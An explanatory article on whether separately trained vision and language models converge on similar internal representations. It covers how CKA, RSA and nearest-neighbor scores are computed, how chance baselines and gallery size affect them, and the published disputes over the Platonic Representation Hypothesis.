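# Representational convergence between AI models and whether it shows shared computation

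## The convergence claim and how similarity is measured

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to arrange the same inputs in similar ways. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer to produce an output. Researchers can record these lists from two networks and compare them. For about a decade, they have found similarities between networks that differ in training data, in design, and even in whether they handle pictures or text. Some researchers conclude that the networks are all approaching the same model of the world. Whether the networks also process information in the same way is a separate question that is much harder to answer from the lists alone.

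### What the hypothesis claims

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the best-known statement of the idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They write that networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces".

The Platonic hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, the training data are the shadows. A photograph and its caption are two projections of the same event. A network that models photographs well and one that models captions well would therefore both be modeling the events behind them, and their internal representations would come to resemble each other. Huh and colleagues use "reality" to mean the joint distribution over the events that generate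 the data, or roughly, which things happen together and how often. They build on an older idea, the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all networks that perform well represent the world alike. The Platonic hypothesis adds that this shared representation reflects reality.

Discussions of the hypothesis often run three claims together:

- The scores are high. Two models, given the same inputs, arrange them in nearly the same way.
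- The scores rise with capability. Better models resemble each other more than worse models do, however large or small the resemblance is.
- The models compute alike. They use corresponding internal variables in the same causal role to produce their outputs, which is what "shared computation" means here.

None of these implies the next. Similarity scores can rise steadily and still be low. They can also be high for two models whose later layers use similar representations in quite different ways.

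Huh and colleagues mainly measured a rise in similarity, and others have read them that way. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), restate the hypothesis as similarity across modalities that grows as networks scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also treats the rise with performance as a central claim, and calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". Ramidi and Scharp (2026) use looser wording in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. They begin from growing evidence that independently trained systems "represent the world in the same way", although they go on to reject the Platonic conclusion. That phrase could easily mislead readers into thinking that the systems also share computation, which *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives reason to doubt. It reports that the representations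 of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters converge mainly in the layers that process the input, and converge most on the hard problems where the models' reasoning fails.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) complain in *Back into Plato's Cave* that researchers usually cite the hypothesis in its broad, appealing form and leave out the narrow conditions of the experiments behind it. Landau and Keren (2026) make a related philosophical complaint in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They distinguish a modest reading, on which models converge toward a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations, from a strong one, on which models are recovering the structure of reality. They think the measurements are compatible with a weaker claim than the strong reading, namely that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

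### From vectors to an alignment score

A representation is the vector of activations that a model produces for an input at a given layer. Ramidi and Scharp give the example of a language model that turns the word "cat" into a list beginning 0.1, −0.4, 0.5. The individual numbers mean little, because if the same network is trained twice from different random starting points, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time. Two models may also use lists of different lengths, so it makes no sense to compare the first number in one with the first number in the other.

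Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, when they wanted to compare a computer model with a brain but had no way to pair the model's units with single cells or with the voxels of a brain scan. They compared the relations between items instead. For example, "cat" may have unrelated coordinates in two models but still lie close to "dog" and far from "truck" in both.

The kernel makes this exact. It is the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs. If $f$ is the function that takes an input to its vector, then

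$$K(x_i,x_j)=\langle f(x_i),f(x_j)\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For vectors of equal length, the inner product is largest when they point the same way. With $n$ inputs the kernel has $n$ rows and $n$ columns whatever the length of the vectors, so the kernels of any two models have the same shape.

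The trick works across modalities too, given paired data. For pairs of an image $x_i$ and its caption $y_i$, one kernel holds the similarities between images according to a vision model, and the other holds the similarities between captions according to a language model. Neither model ever sees the other's kind of data. An alignment score is a number for how similar two such kernels are. (The word has nothing to do with aligning AI to human values.)

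#### The mutual nearest-neighbor score

Huh and colleagues relied on a score that looks only at neighbors. One fixes a set of items, the gallery, and a number $k$. For each item $i$ one finds the $k$ gallery items nearest to it in model A, then the $k$ nearest in model B, and takes the share that appears in both lists. The score is the average of these shares over all $n$ items:

$$s_{\text{NN}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

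If the query is "cat" and $k=2$, the two nearest items might be dog and lion in one model and dog and sofa in the other. The models share one of the two neighbors, so the score for this query is 0.5. A score of 1 over the whole gallery means that every item has the same neighbors in both models, and 0 means that no item has any neighbor in common between them.

The score doesn't depend on the distances or on the order within each list. Dog could be very close to cat in one model and barely among its nearest neighbors in the other without changing the query's score. The score also depends on the gallery, since an item's neighbors are just the nearest items in it, however far away they are.

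#### CKA and RSA

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the whole table. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. Let $K$ and $L$ be the two kernels. Centering removes the effect of where each cloud of vectors happens to sit: $\tilde K=HKH$ and $\tilde L=HLH$, with $H=I-\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. Then

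$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde K)\,\mathrm{tr}(\tilde L\tilde L)}}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The trace in the numerator multiplies the two centered kernels entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator rescales the sum. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) interprets the score as the cosine of the angle between the two centered kernels, each treated as one long vector. The score runs from 0 to 1. The right-hand form is linear CKA written in terms of the activations. $X$ and $Y$ hold one row per input, with each column shifted to average zero, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

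Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two models by correlating their lists of pairwise distances, usually with a rank correlation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed it in neuroscience, in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008).

An invented case shows how far the scores can part. Suppose two models place six items on a line, at these positions:

| | cat | dog | sofa | chair | car | bus |
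|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

With $k=1$ the neighbor score is a perfect 1, because each item's nearest neighbor is its partner in both models. Linear CKA is about 0.25 and RSA (with rank correlation) about 0.32. Both models pair the animals, the furniture and the vehicles, but the animals lie next to the furniture in A and next to the vehicles in B. This difference doesn't affect the neighbor score only because $k$ is small. With $k=3$, the nearest neighbors of "cat" are dog, sofa and chair in A and dog, car and bus in B, an overlap of one third.

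#### What the scores ignore

Anyone designing a similarity score has to decide which differences to ignore. CKA stays the same when a model's vectors are rotated or all multiplied by the same number, but it changes when some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues intended this. They proved that if a score is unaffected by every invertible linear transformation, it gives all full-rank representations the same value once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. They also pointed out that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is sensitive to scale, so the stretched directions may carry information.

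Because of this choice, a low CKA score doesn't prove that two models compute differently. Kornblith and colleagues note that transforming a layer's activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. The network appears to operate as before, yet its CKA with the original can fall well below 1.

The choice of score also affected the original evidence. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found "a very weak trend of alignment between models", even within a single modality. They argued that CKA is too strict because it may not matter whether two models agree on the precise similarity between an orange and Bill Gates. They then varied $k$ in a hybrid of the two measures that equals CKA when $k$ covers the whole gallery. The upward trend became clearer as $k$ decreased.

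This defense of the measure is reasonable, but it narrows what the measure can support. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the idealized hypothesis amounts to agreement on all distances, while the evidence for it comes from neighbor overlap, a far weaker criterion. Two models that agree on all distances have the same neighbors, but two models with the same neighbors can still disagree on distances, as the six items on a line show. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about trends, noting that a rise in one score does not imply convergence in every aspect of the geometry.

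### The original experiments

Huh and colleagues ran two main comparisons, one among vision models and one between vision models and language models.

The vision comparison covered 78 models. Seventeen were vision transformers, ranging from very small to very large and trained on tasks such as classifying images, filling in masked patches, and matching images with text. The other 61 were residual networks, an older design. Of these, 49 shared the same small architecture and type of training objective but were trained on different images, ranging from real photographs to synthetic pictures. One network was untrained and had random weights.

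To measure competence, the team tested each model on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, training only a simple linear classifier on top of the model's features. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 percent of the best result among the 78 models. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the average neighbor score between models within each group, using $k=10$ and 1,000 images from Places-365, a collection of scene photographs.

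Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while those of weak models varied.

The result is suggestive, but the design confounds competence with training data. Models trained on synthetic images probably make up much of the weak groups, and those image sets differ greatly from one another. Strong models will tend to have been trained on large collections of real photographs. Some of their similarity may come from this shared data, and grouping models by transfer performance cannot separate its effect from that of competence.

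The comparison across modalities is more striking because the models have less in common. Language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) were compared with vision transformers of various sizes, most of them trained on images without text. The test set held 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and $k$ was again 10.

A language model produces a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), so the team averaged these into one vector per caption at every layer. For the vision models, they used the vector of a special summary token. They cut off extreme values, which transformers tend to produce, and scaled all vectors to the same length. Because nobody knows in advance which vision and language layers should match, they scored every pair and kept the highest result. Some of these choices mattered a good deal. For example, using only the caption's last token instead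 of the average gave no strong signal.

The team plotted the scores against each language model's skill at predicting text, measured on four million tokens of web pages. Better language models had higher scores with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also had higher scores with the language models. CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, scored higher than the rest, as one would expect, and lost some of that advantage after further training on image classification alone.

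Two smaller results also support convergence. Language models that aligned more closely with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or text, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because larger language models improve on almost everything at once. The team also had a language model summarize very detailed image descriptions at various lengths, and found that longer captions gave higher alignment scores. This fits their view that two modalities can align only as far as they carry the same information. For example, a picture cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no sentence gives the full experience of a solar eclipse.

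The best cross-modal score was about 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their 10 nearest neighbors. This is well above the roughly 0.01 that Koepke and colleagues give for neighbors drawn at random, but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment, with noise accounting for the gap from 1, or poor alignment, with major differences left to explain.

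Their caution is sometimes left out when others discuss the hypothesis. In the original data, cross-modal scores were low and rose with capability across the models then available. Koepke and colleagues reran the original setup with newer models and found that the rise levels off for recent language models. According to You and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that using larger models and searching for the best pair of layers can both inflate raw scores.

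### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks and more data leaves fewer options. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to reach it, and so to have similar representations. The third is simplicity bias, the tendency of deep networks to find simple solutions that fit the data. Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow stronger with model size and narrow the options further.

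These explanations are hypotheses, and the experiments do not test them separately. The capacity argument assumes that a single best representation exists, or at least that the best representations for different training objectives are similar. The paper also acknowledges that two models can learn the same mapping on the training data and still develop distinct internal representations. It relies heavily on simplicity bias to explain why models would converge anyway. The paper supports its account with a derivation for an idealized world, in which certain learners all arrive at a kernel built from pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance.

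If the three pressures work as described, they explain why models would end up with similar representations. They explain less about how a model gets from its input to that representation, or from the representation to an answer.

### Recording activations and changing them

All the evidence described so far is correlational. An experimenter runs two models on the same inputs, records their activations, and computes how well the activations match, without intervening on either model.

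CKA, RSA and the neighbor score are computed only from the activations at the chosen layers, so deleting every later layer would not change the score. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) formally proves that RSA, like CKA, depends only on the representations. We therefore cannot tell from a high score whether the rest of the network uses the structure that produced it. Some researchers do not consider this a new point. According to *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), these measures "were never intended to assert mechanistic or circuit equivalence".

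Landau and Keren reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of mind. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a network receives a picture of a dog, and occasionally when it receives a picture of a horse in bad light. The correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents dogs, with occasional errors, or represents both dogs and badly lit horses. They argue that to decide between these, one has to look at which later parts of the system use the state and how it contributes to success or failure at a task.

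Causal evidence comes from changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) classifies RSA and CKA as correlational methods, and activation patching and stitching as causal ones. In activation patching, an experimenter alters a model's activity and observes the effect downstream. Stitching feeds the output of one model's early layers into the late layers of another.

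The counting task Grant uses in his experiments illustrates the difference. A small network reads a number of symbols and must then produce the same number of responses. Recordings might show that its internal states for five and six symbols lie close together, and that the same is true of a second network. This would raise the alignment score without showing whether either network uses those states to count. To test this, one can take the part of the state that seems to hold the count from a run with three symbols and write it into a run with seven. If the network then gives three responses, it uses that part of its state to count. If it still gives seven, the count that determines its output is stored elsewhere, however closely the recorded states align. One can then copy the same part of the state from one network into the other and check whether the second network produces the number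 of responses that matches the copied count.

Interventions can also mislead. Grant warns that a trained map between two models may succeed by producing a small set of states that are sufficient for the behavior, without capturing the natural variety of the receiving model's states. The two models may then perform the task in different ways even though the output is correct.

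## How much of a similarity score is chance

An alignment score is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated models would score. For the mutual nearest-neighbor score, if the models have nothing in common, the second model's 10 neighbors for an image are a random draw from the other 1,023 items. Each has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among the first model's 10 neighbors, so the expected score is about 0.0098. With $k$ neighbors and $n$ items, the expected score is $k/(n-1)$. This doesn't depend on the number of dimensions in the models' vectors, so large and small models have the same baseline.

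CKA's chance baseline can be far above zero and tends to be higher for larger models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues argue that much of the apparent convergence comes from this baseline and from reporting only the best-matching pair of layers.

### Width

Suppose two models give vectors of $d_x$ and $d_y$ numbers for the same $n$ inputs, and the two sets of vectors are independent. Suppose also that the data are whitened, meaning that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates within a model are correlated. The sample cross-covariance $\tilde C$ is a table with one entry for each pairing of a coordinate in the first model with a coordinate in the second. The true value of every entry is zero, but an estimate from $n$ inputs will miss by a little, and the expected square of the miss is $1/(n-1)$. Adding up all the entries gives

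$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde C\|_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

This sum is the numerator of linear CKA. The denominator is the product of two terms, one for each model, and each term grows only as the square root of that model's width. For two models of width $d$, the baseline is therefore about $d/n$ when $d$ is well below $n$.

Geometrically, random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another in a space with far more dimensions than inputs. Every input is about equally unlike every other, so the kernel is close to a constant on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Any two kernels of this form match, whatever the inputs were.

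This effect also inflates the score when two representations really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two representations share a signal and the number of inputs stays fixed while the vectors get longer, the measured CKA approaches 1, even if the true CKA is, for example, 0.25.

Trained networks do not spread their activations evenly over all dimensions, so the raw width overstates the problem. Shi and colleagues give the exact average of linear CKA over all possible shuffles of the inputs:

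$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,\tilde K)^2}{\|\tilde K\|_F^2}.$$

PR is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension. If a layer's variance is spread evenly over 20 directions, its PR is 20, whether the vectors have 768 entries or 4,096. Two layers with PRs of 20 and 80 would have a baseline of $40/1{,}023$, or about 0.04.

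Researchers comparing networks with brains ran into this problem earlier, because brain recordings often contain many more measurements than stimuli. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) found that ordinary CKA was insensitive to shuffling the data and recommended a debiased version. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) showed that the debiased version can err in the other direction, giving arbitrarily small values for perfectly aligned representations when there are few stimuli and few recorded neurons. This is less of a worry for AI models, where researchers can usually record every unit in a layer.

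### Depth

A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 give 384 pairs of layers. Even if all 384 pairs had the same chance level, the measured scores would scatter around it, and the highest would lie above it. If the chance level is $\mu$, the scatter is $\sigma$ and there are $M$ pairs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{highest score}]\le \mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for a constant $C$. The bound holds even when neighboring layers are very similar, as they usually are. It grows slowly: ten times as many pairs would raise the square root from 2.4 to 2.9.

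Gröger and colleagues compared synthetic "models" made of independent random numbers. The highest CKA score across layer pairs was greater with 128 layers than with 2, although the layers were unrelated. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the highest corrected score still left some inflation.

Real layers also differ in effective dimension, so some pairs have a higher chance level than others. For the LLaMA language models, Shi and colleagues found that the chance threshold for the highest score was typically within 0.002 of the largest baseline for any single layer pair. This suggests that a few layers with high effective dimension raise the threshold more than taking the highest of many scores does.

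### Correcting the score by shuffling

The correction that Gröger and colleagues propose is a permutation test with a rescaling step at the end. It works for any similarity score with a known maximum:

1. Compute the final statistic on the true pairs. If this is the highest CKA over all layer pairs, compute all the pairs and take the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner, using the same shuffle in every layer, and compute the same statistic again. Repeat this $K$ times. The team used 200 to 500 shuffles.
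3. Put the true score together with the $K$ shuffled scores, sort them from low to high, and take the one at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ as the threshold $\tau$. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $K=200$, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. Rescale the true score $s$, whose maximum is $s_{\max}$:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Shuffling changes only which image is paired with which caption. Each model's width, depth and distribution of vectors stay the same, so they inflate the shuffled scores as much as the unshuffled score.

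In an invented example, a pair of small models has a raw CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, so its calibrated score is $0.15/0.75=0.20$. A pair of larger models has a raw CKA of 0.46 and a threshold of 0.34, so its calibrated score is $0.12/0.66\approx0.18$. The larger pair has a higher raw score than the small pair but a slightly lower calibrated score. Calibration hardly changes the neighbor score. With a threshold of 0.012, a raw score of 0.16 becomes 0.15.

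With $\alpha=0.05$, unrelated models get a calibrated score above zero at most 5 percent of the time. This guarantee assumes the inputs are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. If the test set contains groups of related inputs, such as many frames from each of a few videos, the shuffling has to account for the grouping.

### The vision and language results after correction

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original cross-modal comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs, again taking the highest score over all layers. For each measure they computed the correlation between the scores and the language models' capability ranking, before and after calibration:

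| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbor, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbor, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of vectors remain after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. Recomputing it for every shuffle is slow, so the Procrustes figures cover only the 48 pairs that include a DINOv2 vision model.

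The team writes that the CKA trend "disappears", which is a rather strong word for a correlation of 0.45. All 204 pairs were significantly above chance at the 5 percent level on both CKA and the neighbor score. The models therefore share some global structure, but after calibration there is little evidence that they share more of it as they get better.

Comparisons between language models and video models gave similar results. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with capability. Neighbor overlap rose with language-model capability, but only for the two largest sizes of the video model.

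From these results the team proposes the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, according to which capable models converge on shared local neighborhoods, or "who is near whom". The name comes from Aristotle's discussion of relatives in the *Categories*. They say that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic hypothesis, since agreement on neighbors is the weaker of the two claims. The correction also takes away less of the original evidence than it may seem to, since Huh and colleagues had themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA and had relied on neighbor overlap instead. (Whether 10 neighbors out of 1,024 items really count as "local" is a separate dispute.)

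Another part of the Aristotelian hypothesis is that models agree on which items are neighbors but not on how far away those neighbors are. The evidence for this part is weaker and comes from a version of CKA whose kernel gives weight only to very close points. At the narrowest setting, the raw scores were near 1, the calibrated scores were near 0, and most pairs were indistinguishable from chance. But a kernel this narrow makes any model's table nearly the diagonal one described above, so a test has little to detect. At wider settings, the agreement was significant.

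### Replies to the reanalysis

Shi and colleagues accept that CKA needs a baseline but dispute the conclusion about global structure. They object to the use of the highest score over layers, because the layers with the highest true score need not be the ones with the highest chance level. Suppose the best match between two large models is in layers with a baseline of 0.10, while another pair of layers has a baseline of 0.25. The shuffled maximum will then be about 0.25, and calibration will subtract that from a match whose own baseline is 0.10. If larger models have more extreme layers of this kind, calibration can erase a real trend.

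They tested this on four families of language models, using the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over vision models. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA. For Pythia it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89, because the raw score rose faster with size than the threshold did. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

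This is a good reason not to treat the loss of the CKA trend as settled, but the team's explanation is incomplete. If the only problem were that calibration uses the wrong layer's baseline, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum should help. The team predicted that the LLaMA trend would keep its sign under that procedure, but it fell to −0.88. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families also had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

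The two groups' results for debiased CKA are hard to reconcile. The measure's chance level is zero for every pair of layers, and by Shi and colleagues' formula, shuffled scores on 1,024 inputs should vary around zero by only about 0.0014. Calibration should therefore change little. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, it moved the trend by 0.06 or less, but Gröger and colleagues report that the trend dropped from 0.65 to −0.01.

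Shi and colleagues also found that the trends depend on how the activations are prepared. With extreme values cut off, as in the original experiments, the middle layers of BLOOMZ showed trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap after the chance level was subtracted. Without the cutoff, the trends were −1.00 and −0.92. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but the cutoff changes neighbor overlap as well as CKA, so it matters for the Aristotelian hypothesis as much as for the Platonic one.

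You et al. dispute that the shared structure is only local. They connect all the items in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the network that joins every item with the least total link length, and count the links that two models share. By this measure, they find global convergence as well. Shi et al. reply that such a tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. In their vision-language pairs, these links made up about 88 percent of the shared ones, so most of the "global" score repeats the neighbor score with $k=1$. The number of remaining shared links exceeded chance in nearly all pairs but showed no clear trend with model size.

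### Noise in the training data

Chance also affects what models learn in the first place. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy datasets from the same source and asked how well an item's neighbors in one network predict its neighbors in another. For a simple two-layer linear network they derived the correlation $\rho$ between what two such networks learn. It depends on the signal-to-noise ratio $r$ and on $a$, the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions:

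$$\rho=\frac{r}{r+\frac{1}{a-1}}\ \ (a>1),\qquad \rho=\frac{a\,r}{r+\frac{1}{1-a}}\ \ (a<1).$$

With equal signal and noise ($r=1$), the correlation is 0.17 at $a=0.5$, falls to 0.09 at $a=1.1$, and rises to 0.8 at $a=5$. It is lowest near $a=1$, where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly and so also fits the noise. Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks and with real datasets. They also found that greater alignment did not always come with better performance on new data.

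The sample size here is the number of training examples, whereas $n$ in the baseline formulas is the number of test inputs. Calibration would not remove the dip, because two networks that have fitted different noise really have different representations. A change in a calibrated score may therefore reflect how much training data there was and how clean it was.

### What a shuffled baseline can establish

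A score higher than those from shuffled pairings shows that the score depends on which caption goes with which image. But crude agreement can produce this result. Suppose two models both separate pictures of dogs from pictures of cars but arrange the individual dogs in unrelated ways. Shuffling matches some dogs with cars, so the true pairing would still easily score higher. *Dogs aren't Cars* makes a related criticism of CKA, arguing that when a test set spans many categories, agreement about categories dominates the score. In its vision experiments, the lowest-capacity models aligned most tightly.

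The shuffling test also does not show why the pairing carries information. Two models might have learned the same statistical regularities from similar training data but use them in different ways, or they might run the same procedure on their inputs. Shuffling cannot distinguish these possibilities because it only rearranges activations that the researchers have already recorded. Comparison with untrained networks can help show how much of the similarity required learning.

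## What models agree on: broad categories or fine detail

Two models can score above a shuffled baseline even if they agree only on broad categories. One way to look for finer agreement is to search for each model's nearest neighbors in a larger set of items.

Koepke and colleagues explain why with a photograph of a car and its caption. If a small gallery has only one other car, that car is the closest match for both the vision model and the language model, because everything else is even less similar. In a gallery with thousands of cars, the vision model's closest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption for the same model of car. Both matches are sensible, but they are different items, so with $k=1$ the score for this query drops from 1 to 0 even though neither model has changed.

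The original experiments used a small gallery of 1,024 Wikipedia images. For DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbor is 0.80 in that gallery and 0.91 in a gallery of a million. For the captions, represented by the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, the average is 0.50 in the small gallery and 0.76 in the large one. Some nearest neighbors in the small gallery have little to do with the query.

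How fine a similarity the test detects depends on $k/n$, the ratio of neighbors to items. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1 percent, which may include most of a broad category, while ten out of 15 million are the nearest 0.00007 percent.

### Scores in larger galleries

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and enlarged the gallery to 1 million Wikipedia pairs, and then to 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. They first removed duplicates, since two copies of the same picture would count as agreement. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, enlarging the gallery from 1,024 to 15 million items lowered the score from 0.135 to 0.008 with $k=10$ and from 0.058 to 0.001 with $k=1$. Most of the remaining matches in the large galleries were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same photograph cropped a few pixels differently.

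A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for 10 neighbors among 15 million items. The models share some information at this scale. But two identical representations would score 1 in a gallery of any size, so a score far above chance is not evidence that the representations are nearly the same.

The drop would mean little if it occurred for any two models, so the team ran the same test on pairs that handle the same kind of data. With $k=1$, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size, and two DINOv2 models scored between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2 paired with CLIP scored lower but was also fairly stable. Same-modality scores fell by at most a factor of two, compared with a factor of 50 for the cross-modal score.

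These controls don't perfectly match the cross-modal case, because two language models read identical captions and two vision models see identical photographs, but a photograph and its caption contain different information. If the caption omits the car's pose, no language model can sort captions by pose. To test whether this difference explained the fall in scores, the team had a Gemini model write new captions, averaging 478 words each, for the million Wikipedia images. The scores rose overall but still fell as the gallery grew. They also fell when the team chose the best layers again at each gallery size, and when it used larger models or models from other families. Tests with video and audio in place of images, on galleries of up to 100,000 items, showed the same pattern.

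When $k$ is set to 1 percent of the gallery size $n$, the cross-modal score stays about the same as the gallery grows. In the largest gallery, this means comparing each item's 150,000 nearest neighbors. Vision and language models therefore agree on roughly which 1 percent of items belong near a given one, but agree much less on the order within that 1 percent.

In the million-item gallery, the link with capability also holds only for coarse agreement. Stronger language models still score higher with DINOv2 at $k=n/100$, but no longer do at $k=10$. The original evidence for convergence was therefore evidence of coarse agreement. Many later studies have the same limit. For example, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) acknowledges the gallery effect but measures alignment at $k=10$ on samples of 1,024 pairs.

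### Several captions for one image

Another of the team's experiments lowered the neighbor score just as sharply, but the drop has more to do with the score than with the models. The original test pairs each image with exactly one caption, although an image can have many good captions and a caption can fit many images.

Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each image and added the captions to the gallery one at a time. The score with $k=10$ fell from 0.110 to 0.008. When they instead added generated images, up to 12 per caption, it fell from 0.119 to 0.012. The score declined similarly for Wikipedia images that have several real captions.

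Once an image has 11 captions, the nearest neighbors of one caption are mostly the other 10. The vision model has only one copy of the image, so the image's nearest neighbors are other images. The two lists therefore hardly overlap, even if the models agree perfectly about which images and captions are alike.

CKA and RSA, computed on the same features, barely changed as the captions were added. CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50, and RSA stayed between 0.37 and 0.40. The team therefore treats this drop as a limitation of the protocol. The fall in larger one-to-one galleries is better evidence about the models, because same-modality pairs went through the same test without collapsing.

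### Whether the surviving agreement is local

These results matter for the Aristotelian hypothesis that models share local neighborhoods, which is based on the neighbor score still trending upward after calibration. Gröger and colleagues also used 1,024 items, mainly with $k=10$, so they compared roughly the nearest 1 percent of items. Koepke and colleagues reply that the nearest 1 percent is still coarse structure, and that the "local" agreement that survived calibration and the "global" agreement that disappeared therefore both reflect the same coarse overlap.

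This dispute is partly about what "local" means. The Aristotelian hypothesis holds up in galleries of every size tested if "local" means the nearest 1 percent, but it fails for vision and language models if "local" means an item's closest handful of neighbors in a rich collection.

However, this reply does not explain why calibration affected the two scores' trends differently in the experiments of Gröger and colleagues. If both scores reflect the same coarse overlap, we would expect calibration to affect their trends alike. Global agreement also persisted in those experiments, and only its trend with capability weakened.

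Koepke and colleagues also object that the original Wikipedia captions in that test are short and noisy. They generated captions of various lengths for the same 1,024 images. As these grew longer, calibrated cross-modal CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82 and RSA from 0.48 to 0.64. The Wikipedia captions scored below even the shortest generated ones, which suggests that the Wikipedia captions lowered the scores in the original test.

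### Newer language models

Even in the small gallery, the rise with capability seems to have stalled. Koepke and colleagues took 19 language models used by Huh and colleagues, fitted a straight line predicting each model's neighbor score with DINOv2 from its benchmark result, and applied the line to 36 newer models. They judged the predictions by

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2},$$

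where $a_i$ is a new model's actual score, $\hat a_i$ the score the line predicts, and $\bar a$ the new models' average. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. At 0 the line does no better than guessing the average for every model, and below 0 it does worse. The table gives averages over four sizes of DINOv2:

| Benchmark | Fit to the 19 original models | Prediction for the 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|
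| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 |

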